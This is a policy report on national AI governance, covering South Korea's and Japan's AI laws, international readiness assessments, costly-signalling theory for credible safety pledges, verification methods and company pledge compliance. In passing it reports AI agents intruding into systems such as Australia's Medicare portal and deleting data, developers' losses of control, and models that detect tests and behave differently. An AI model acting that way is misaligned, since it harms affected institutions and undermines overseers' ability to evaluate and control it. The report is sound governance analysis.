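South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law that covers frontier models, took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government has so far chosen not to enforce most of it. The act has separate rules for generative AI, "high-impact" systems in fields such as energy and transport, and "high-performance AI", its term for the most capable systems.

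*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026) gives the compute threshold for high-performance AI as 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. The figure comes from the official notice of the Act's enforcement decree. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry said in December 2025 that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

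South Korea's law covers a model only if it meets the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Just before the law took effect, the Korean government said that no existing model in Korea or abroad met these criteria, The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports. This was surprising because California's law, which has the same compute threshold and had come into force three weeks earlier, was plainly aimed at companies already in business. Korea's extra conditions may explain the difference. The more powerful models released since then may meet Korea's criteria.

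Article 32 of the Act requires operators of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how they have carried out these duties. This covers more of the emergency cycle than California's law does, because it requires a company to be able to respond as well as to write a report. However, Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident to the government. If an agent broke into a server in Seoul, its developer could have a good response system and still leave the ministry uninformed for weeks.

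South Korea's minister can order an operator to suspend or correct a violation, a power that no British minister has for frontier models. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry can impose a fine only after a company ignores an order, and that the Act carries no criminal penalties. A large developer could easily afford the fine, so compliance would depend mostly on its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

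For now, even that fine is mostly suspended. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised a grace period of at least one year. During 2026 it generally defers investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes the grace period as lasting several years and quotes official documents that compare its effect to a "regulatory moratorium". The government has said extensions are possible, which may explain the difference in length. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, which caused little direct harm, would probably not qualify for the exception.

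Two less noticed parts of the Act may be more useful in an emergency. The Act gives Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks. It also requires some foreign operators to appoint a representative in Korea, so officials would have a named person to contact.

### Japan's act without penalties

In 2025 Japan passed an AI law, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technologies. It asks companies to make active use of AI and to cooperate with the government's AI policies. Under the act, the government draws up a national AI plan, issues guidelines in line with international norms, studies cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and advises companies based on its findings. The act contains no penalties, so officials cannot use it to make companies follow the advice.

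The AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's economy ministry last updated in March 2026, contain more of the practical detail. This arrangement may work quite well with Japanese companies, which deal with the same ministries every year and have reason to stay on good terms with them. Japan would have much less influence over an American developer if the developer's agent entered a Japanese hospital's network. Officials could study the case and offer advice, but they could not use the act to demand the agent's logs.

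### The assessment of 24 countries

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published a wider comparison of 24 countries, including all those above. It covers six dimensions of readiness, divided into 22 indicators. These are split further into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an official channel exists for reporting AI incidents. The researchers used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and graded each country on each indicator from S (the highest) to D. They treated S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

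| Indicator | Countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Continuous risk monitoring | 16 of 24 |
| Incident response and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notice and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 of 24 |
| System registration, auditing and anomaly detection | 6 of 24 |
| Control over deployment | 5 of 24 |

Many more governments publish information about AI risks than receive reports of AI incidents. Grades across the six dimensions show the same pattern. In institutions and organisation, 51 percent of grades were S or A, compared with 34 percent in technical safety and evaluation and 27 percent in accountability. High-income countries did better overall than the two lower-income groups, which had similar results.

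A country can reach Tier A for monitoring, as 16 did, without anyone testing a model. It qualifies if an official body is responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report exists, and the government either publishes such reports regularly or has issued at least one warning. The indicator for red teaming and system-level evaluation is closer to technical monitoring, which examines what models can do. Fewer than 40 percent of the countries reached the top two tiers on that indicator.

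The low figure for control over deployment is more informative, because Tier A on that indicator requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Some governments outside the five may have adequate powers they have not yet needed, but nobody knows how those powers would work under pressure.

### Grading China's emergency response

The appendix sets out the rules for each tier, so an outsider can apply them. For emergency response they are as follows:

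- **Tier S:** a plan covering AI, a post-incident review, either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery, and either an exercise or a real incident that officials handled.
- **Tier A:** a plan, an exercise or a handled incident, and any one of coordination, review or recovery.
- **Tier B:** a plan, plus coordination, an exercise or a handled incident.
- **Tier C:** a plan, an exercise or a handled incident.
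- **Tier D:** none of these.

China clearly has a plan, because its National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security among the risks to monitor. Its agencies also coordinate with each other. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems", which has defined responsibilities in emergencies since the early 2000s. The national plan brings AI into that framework, so China should reach at least Tier B.

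China's place in Tier A depends on whether it has held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident since 2024. The best candidate for an incident involves OpenClaw, an agent that Chinese agencies warned about and restricted in early 2026. If OpenClaw had already deleted somebody's data when the agencies acted, they were handling an incident and China belongs in Tier A. If they acted only on what the agent might do, they issued a good early warning, which counts under a different indicator, and China stays in Tier B. A record of an exercise would also put China in Tier A, and the World Internet Conference's researchers may have found one.

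Under these rules, a single drill would therefore move China up a tier, however well or badly it went. Officials would get the same grade whether they took ten minutes or two days to find the right engineer at a cloud company.

Oddly, Australia would benefit from the Medicare breach if the same rules applied next year. Its government dealt with the breach in September, after the cutoff date, so next year it would count as an incident that officials had handled. That is enough for Tier C, even without an emergency plan for AI. The agency's failure to notice the intruder for almost three months would not lower the grade.

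### Published arrangements and actual performance

The World Internet Conference acknowledges some of these limits. It does not treat adopting a rule as proof that anyone has carried it out, and for some facts it requires a record of enforcement, an exercise or a response. It also warns that a country may have an arrangement even if no evidence of it was found. But it measures only whether something happened and left a public record, not whether it worked.

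This favours governments that publish a lot. For example, to reach Tier A for incident reporting, a country needs official records of specific incidents that the authorities received or handled. California's confidential incident reports may be useful to the state, but they cannot count towards the American grade until officials publish something about them.

The 24 results also overlap because EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy. One regulation can therefore raise all three grades. US state laws may count towards the national grade, even though a California law does nothing to help a federal agency respond to an incident in Ohio.

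The group that wrote the assessment comes from Renmin University, Beijing-AISI, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself, all based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who heads Beijing-AISI, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Experts from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, SaferAI and the British Standards Institution also contributed. Countries score higher on some indicators if they have a safety institute or have published a safety benchmark. Beijing-AISI has published such a benchmark, so the group was partly grading its own field. These ties are a reason to check China's grades with particular care, but not to dismiss the assessment, because anyone can apply the published rules to the same public documents.

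The World Internet Conference does not combine the grades into a single score or rank the countries. This is sensible, because a single score would hide the difference between a country with strict laws but no response team and one with skilled testers but no laws. It is also diplomatically convenient for an international body that wants governments to cooperate with it.

A Chinese index published in July ranked China second in the world, behind the United States (China Daily, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai compared 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, weighted equally. Part of the score reflects the supply of open-weight models, so a country could rise in the ranking by releasing a powerful model that nobody can recall. Such a release may be good for access,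 but it is not evidence of safety.

### An independent check on twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. The paper, written for The Future Society and Arcadia Impact, an AI governance programme, examines individual legal provisions in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Its data run to 30 July 2026. It leaves out China and the United States, so it cannot be used to check either country's grades. It is a working paper and may still be revised.

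Their results agree with the Beijing assessment on the main point but are less favourable in the detail. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Britain's combination of good testers and no power to compel therefore seems common.

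They also found gaps in incident reporting that *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* had identified in the EU and California. One is that there is no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. For example, OpenAI has sent more than 100 notices about its agents. An official who saw only one might reasonably file it away, but would conclude from all of them that something was wrong with the agents.

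Comparisons between countries go out of date quickly, and specialists disagree even on simple facts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) asserts that by May 2026 no jurisdiction except the EU required AI-specific incident reports, although California's law had then been in force for four months. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that people in the field define, categorise and report incidents inconsistently, which makes individual incidents hard to compare. Two countries that report the same number of incidents may therefore have counted different things.

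There is also disagreement over whether countries like South Korea and Japan should try to regulate frontier developers at all. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that states without a frontier developer have little bargaining power with those companies and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. He has a point about bargaining power, as the size of Korea's fines suggests. But rules on deployment would not have covered the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because it was an internal OpenAI model that nobody had deployed in Australia.

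Smaller countries may instead benefit from other countries' rules. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that this benefit is limited, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents to European customers and the minimum to everyone else. They also cite the counterargument that the EU's Code of Practice requires changes to the model itself, which protect users everywhere. These arguments can both be right. A hospital in Osaka may benefit from a safeguard that a developer built to meet EU requirements, but if the safeguard fails, the developer will report the incident to the EU's AI Office and not to Japan.

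## What makes a national pledge credible to outsiders

Countries without a frontier developer depend largely on other governments' promises. Japan, for example, has little power over the agents that an American company is testing, so Japanese officials have to judge whether the US government will keep those agents under control. A speech does not help them much, because it requires no sacrifice, and a government that only wants credit for controlling dangerous AI can give the same speech as one that intends to do it.

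### Promises that are expensive to break

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to explain how a state could make others believe it by tying its own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public promise and their own voters would punish them for breaking it. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever they do next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders do not always behave this way, which Fearon treated as a puzzle.

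*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET brief, applies these ideas to AI. It counts public promises to test models as tying hands, and registration requirements and testing facilities as sunk costs. It adds two more kinds of cost from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Installment costs, such as accounting for the chips in data centres, fall due over several years. Reducible costs, such as investment in more interpretable AI models, come up front, but the sender can offset them later through its own conduct.

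An example with invented numbers shows when a pledge separates sincere countries from insincere ones. Suppose a country gains $10 billion in trade and cooperation if others believe its safety pledge. A sincere country would take the promised measures anyway, so the pledge costs it nothing extra. An insincere country would skip them, but would lose $30 billion if others found out.

If outsiders detect a broken pledge one time in five, the insincere country expects to lose $6 billion and gain $10 billion, so it makes the pledge too and outsiders learn nothing from it. If they detect a broken pledge half the time, the expected loss rises to $15 billion and bluffing no longer pays. A country loses by bluffing when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss if detected and *B* the benefit of being believed. Even a severe penalty therefore does not deter bluffing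 if nobody checks. Here, *L* is $30 billion and *B* is $10 billion, so the chance of detection must exceed one in three.

Sunk costs work differently because both countries pay the same amount. Suppose the signal is a testing institute that costs $12 billion. The insincere country gains only the $10 billion from being believed, so it would lose $2 billion by building one. The sincere country gains that $10 billion plus, say, $5 billion from learning what the testers find, so it comes out $3 billion ahead. If the institute cost less than $10 billion, both countries would build it, and only the sincere country would build it at a price between $10 billion and $15 billion. Above $15 billion, neither would.

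These sums assume that the stakes and the government stay the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why AI makes this assumption doubtful. It examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. First, AI could greatly increase what a country gains by breaking its word. Suppose that skipping the tests on a new model would be worth $40 billion and the expected penalty is $15 billion. Even a country that meant its pledge would come out $25 billion ahead by breaking it. Second, intentions change when new leaders take office or existing ones change their minds.

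Voters may also be a weak check. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. One alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible, but some of the most promising versions depend on technology that does not exist yet. A government rarely has to remove all doubt, though, because a rival that is merely unsure of its intentions may need only modest reassurance.

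### Evidence that an outsider can check

A determined government could fake almost any evidence of its commitment to AI safety, but some kinds are much harder to fake than others. *Fakeability* is how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. The term comes from *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers signal good intentions.

The fines and bans a government has imposed are better evidence that it will enforce a pledge than the maximum penalty in its statute. A government could still look strict by punishing only small companies, foreign companies or trivial breaches, so it matters whom it punished and for what. When China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove a face-swap app, it showed that it enforces security assessments. Outsiders could not infer from that order how it would treat a leading Chinese developer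 whose model gave advice on growing a pathogen.

Money and staff are harder to fake, though a ministry can announce the same sum twice or give existing employees new titles. A foreign official could ask how many of the agency's staff are able to run a biological or cyber test next week.

A government could easily fake access for outside testers by inviting friendly ones, or by letting a developer give testers a weaker model and only two days to examine it. Testers with real access choose their own tests, examine the model without its usual filters, and can publish bad results without permission.

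A government that publishes embarrassing incidents gives up a reputation for competence that an insincere government would want to keep. But it could admit small failures to hide a large one, so outsiders need a second count of incidents to compare with the official one. California's lawsuit provided such a count of OpenAI's losses of control.

Rehearsed plans are better than unrehearsed ones, but officials can stage an exercise in which everyone knows the answers beforehand. An exercise would be more convincing if officials published a report on what went wrong and then ran a second one to test the fixes.

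An insincere government would be least willing to put safety ahead of growth or military advantage, because it would have to accept a loss. Even when a government does this, its motive may be unclear. For example, banning a foreign model on safety grounds also protects the government's own companies from competition. Restricting a successful domestic model is much better evidence that the government is sincere.

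### Checking documents, behaviour and hardware

The easiest way to verify a pledge is to compare what a government or company has promised with what the rules require. Anyone can do this now, but it works poorly when the promise is vague, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

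Government institutes already test how models behave, which provides evidence that does not depend on the developer's description. But a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

Testers also need to know that the model they examined is the one the developer uses. A cryptographic fingerprint would help. This short code is calculated from the model's weights and changes if anyone alters even one of them. The tester records the code, and an inspector later recalculates it from the model in use. The calculation is easy, but the inspector needs access to the developer's machines, and every legitimate update also changes the code.

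Checks on computing hardware could show whether a country is keeping a promise to limit or declare large training runs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips can work out how soon a site could cross either threshold.

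Inspectors could already count the chips at a site that a government has declared. Proving that the country has no undeclared sites is much harder, although satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that very large sites need. To learn what the chips were computing, inspectors would need records that the operator could not falsify. No government appears to give foreign inspectors this kind of access to its AI data centres. Chip counts would also have done little about the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because the problem was what the agent did, not how much computation went into training it.

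The World Internet Conference calls on countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. For now, document review and voluntary tests are the realistic options for rival states verifying each other's commitments.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Developers and governments can reasonably object that inspection would expose secrets they need to protect. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. A foreign inspector who learned how a model breaks into networks could pass the method to their own government. CSET acknowledges this conflict between transparency and security, but points out that governments can choose whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability.

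Testers could work in the developer's building, on its machines, and take away only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the model passed a biological test. A fingerprint can confirm a model's identity without revealing its weights. The two sides could also appoint inspectors from a third country. These measures would protect most commercial secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the inspectors' honesty, since nobody else could repeat the test. They would also work less well for military systems, where even the list of questions may be secret.

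Many companies could publish more without taking any of these steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accept that complete openness about the security of model weights would be dangerous. But for each security measure they looked for, at least one company had published enough to show it had that measure, so the others could probably disclose as much safely.

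### How well companies kept the pledges that governments collected

Wang and colleagues assessed whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

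Scores averaged about 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with its AI safety institute.

A company might have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, so the scores partly measure disclosure. Some scores are also too high. The companies' best average was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them built no audio or image models and met most of the requirements by default. The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

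The White House collected these promises without creating a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report publicly, for example after six months. The White House could have included both requirements in the original pledges at very little cost to the government.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short of at least part of the promise. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the companies without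 one included Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese signatories.

Companies found it easier to publish a framework than to write a strong one. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable, although low scores were to be expected when judging AI companies by the demanding standards of much older industries.

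Some frameworks had also become weaker without a clear explanation. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies had written, not whether they followed it.

The most recent of these assessments suggests that the pledges have weakened further. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no full safety framework two years after they promised one in Seoul.

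The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. The grades may also understate safety efforts in China. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. The loss of the pause pledges is harder to dispute, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

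A government that presents company pledges as its own safety policy therefore has a weak case unless it checks whether companies keep them. The table uses public evidence to apply the earlier tests to four governments.

| Evidence | China | EU | US, federal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties used | Yes, for content and missed assessments | None so far under the rules for frontier models | None under a frontier AI law; export controls used | None; no frontier AI law |
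| Money and staff | No separate budget for its safety association in 2025 | About 125 staff in the AI Office | About $10 million a year for its testing centre | About eight times the American amount |
| Outside testers | Public models and voluntary access | Legal power, but slow access to Mythos | Voluntary access before release | Voluntary access, which the US has blocked |
| Embarrassing incidents published | No clear case | No clear case | No clear case | AISI's own testing incident |
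| Rehearsal | No AI exercise found | No AI exercise found | CISA exercise with industry | Outside challenge to its crisis capabilities |
| Conduct when safety is costly | Restricted OpenClaw in state bodies | Delayed high-risk rules, kept frontier rules | Suspended an American model; opposes state laws | Promised a law in 2024 and has not introduced it |

### Two readings of China

One reason to think China is sincere is that its officials and scientists have been warning about AI for years. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI collected these statements as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. They show that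 the concern predates this year's incidents, but they are speeches, and MIRI chose them to support its case.

The people involved are better evidence of credibility. Singer and colleagues trace China's safety association, CnAISDA, to a small group of scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s, and think its experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may have influenced Xi. Andrew Yao, one of the association's leaders and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

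Xi's own language has changed too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on his Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that safety used to appear near the end of leaders' remarks, if at all. She suggests that Chinese leaders took the subject more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier.

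The other reading is that China talks about safety mainly to gain influence abroad. Despite their view of the experts, Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA primarily because it wanted to join global discussions. Because CnAISDA speaks to foreigners and does not test models, it lets China take part without burdening its developers. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety remains secondary to AI development and economic growth. The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. Arcesati points out that Chinese policy has used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

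China's AI safety pledges probably reflect both some scientists' fear of catastrophe and the government's desire for diplomatic influence. These scientists can persuade the government to give them a platform, but it can still refuse to give them power over companies. This is consistent with China's compulsory tests, which cover content but not biological weapons or self-replication. An outsider should therefore believe that influential people in China are worried, but should not assume that the state will hold back a valuable model.

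Open-weight models could provide a clearer test of China's commitment to safety. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes their popularity abroad as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. If China stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model's weights, it would give up some of that influence. However, Arcesati warns that China could also limit access to its models to keep valuable technology at home. A published test result showing the danger would help outsiders tell whether the motive was safety.

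### European powers and postponements

The EU has bound itself more firmly than the other three. The duties it places on frontier developers are in a statute, which the Commission can't repeal alone. Member states and members of the European Parliament can also see when the Commission fails to use its powers and can criticise it publicly.

The Digital Omnibus showed how the EU can loosen its own legal commitments. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems less than a week before most of them were due to apply. A company could reasonably conclude that complaining long enough about the next deadline may get it postponed too. But legislators did not change the frontier duties, so the delay is only indirect evidence of how firmly the EU will hold to them.

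Enforcement is a bigger doubt. Fining OpenAI or Google would take some political courage, given Trump's threats of retaliation, but it would not show that the EU is willing to hold back its own industry. Mistral is a better test because it is Europe's leading AI developer and finished last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. The low grade does not mean Mistral has broken the law. If one of its models comes under the systemic-risk rules, foreign governments will learn a lot from whether the AI Office examines it as closely as it would an American model.

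### The American accord and the promise never to "stifle" AI

On 29 September 2026, the day leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The two promises are compatible as long as safety measures don't delay AI development, as when a company appoints an auditor and a board committee. But if the auditor finds that a model is too dangerous to release, Trump can't keep both promises.

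In Fearon's terms, a president who makes both promises in public has not tied his hands. If he let a company ignore its auditor, he could say he was keeping his promise not to hold AI back. The accord would be more credible if the White House had said in advance what it would do when a company broke it.

The government's actions are more convincing than the accord. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with added safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. An administration that cared only about growth would not have issued these orders, because they hurt leading American companies.

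The orders are still weak evidence of a safety commitment that other countries can rely on. They used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, so a rival could read them as an attempt to keep a powerful weapon in American hands. Such controls also made it harder for European officials to verify the safety of Mythos. Without published criteria for suspending a model, nobody abroad can predict when the government will do it again.

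Changes of government add to the uncertainty. President Biden's successor revoked his executive order on AI. The companies' 2023 pledges formally survived, but it is easy to leave a pledge in place when nobody monitors it. Legislation would be harder to reverse, but Congress has not passed any for frontier models. California has gone as far as suing OpenAI, but a foreign country can't treat a state's lawsuit as a federal promise.

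### British testing without a British law

Britain provides the strongest evidence of spending and competence. AISI's budget has paid for expertise that an insincere government would have little reason to build. The institute also disclosed the incident in its own tests, which a body concerned only with its reputation would have tried to conceal.

The Cabinet Office let a red team challenge its assessment of national response capabilities, which is another good sign, although the assessment covered all kinds of crises. Outsiders would learn more from an exercise in which officials had to stop an AI agent, especially if the government published the mistakes they made.

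The main reason to doubt Britain's pledge is that no statute backs it. Ministers seem to have suffered little political damage for failing to introduce the bill they promised in 2024, which suggests that British voters do not yet punish this kind of broken promise. AISI's tests cost the government money but do not oblige it to act on a bad result, so they are better evidence that the government wants to know about a danger than that it would stop one.

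A law would test the government's sincerity because AISI could lose some of the developers' goodwill over it. If Burnham introduced a frontier AI bill before seeking his Manchester Compact, he would be accepting at home the kind of limits he plans to ask of other leaders.
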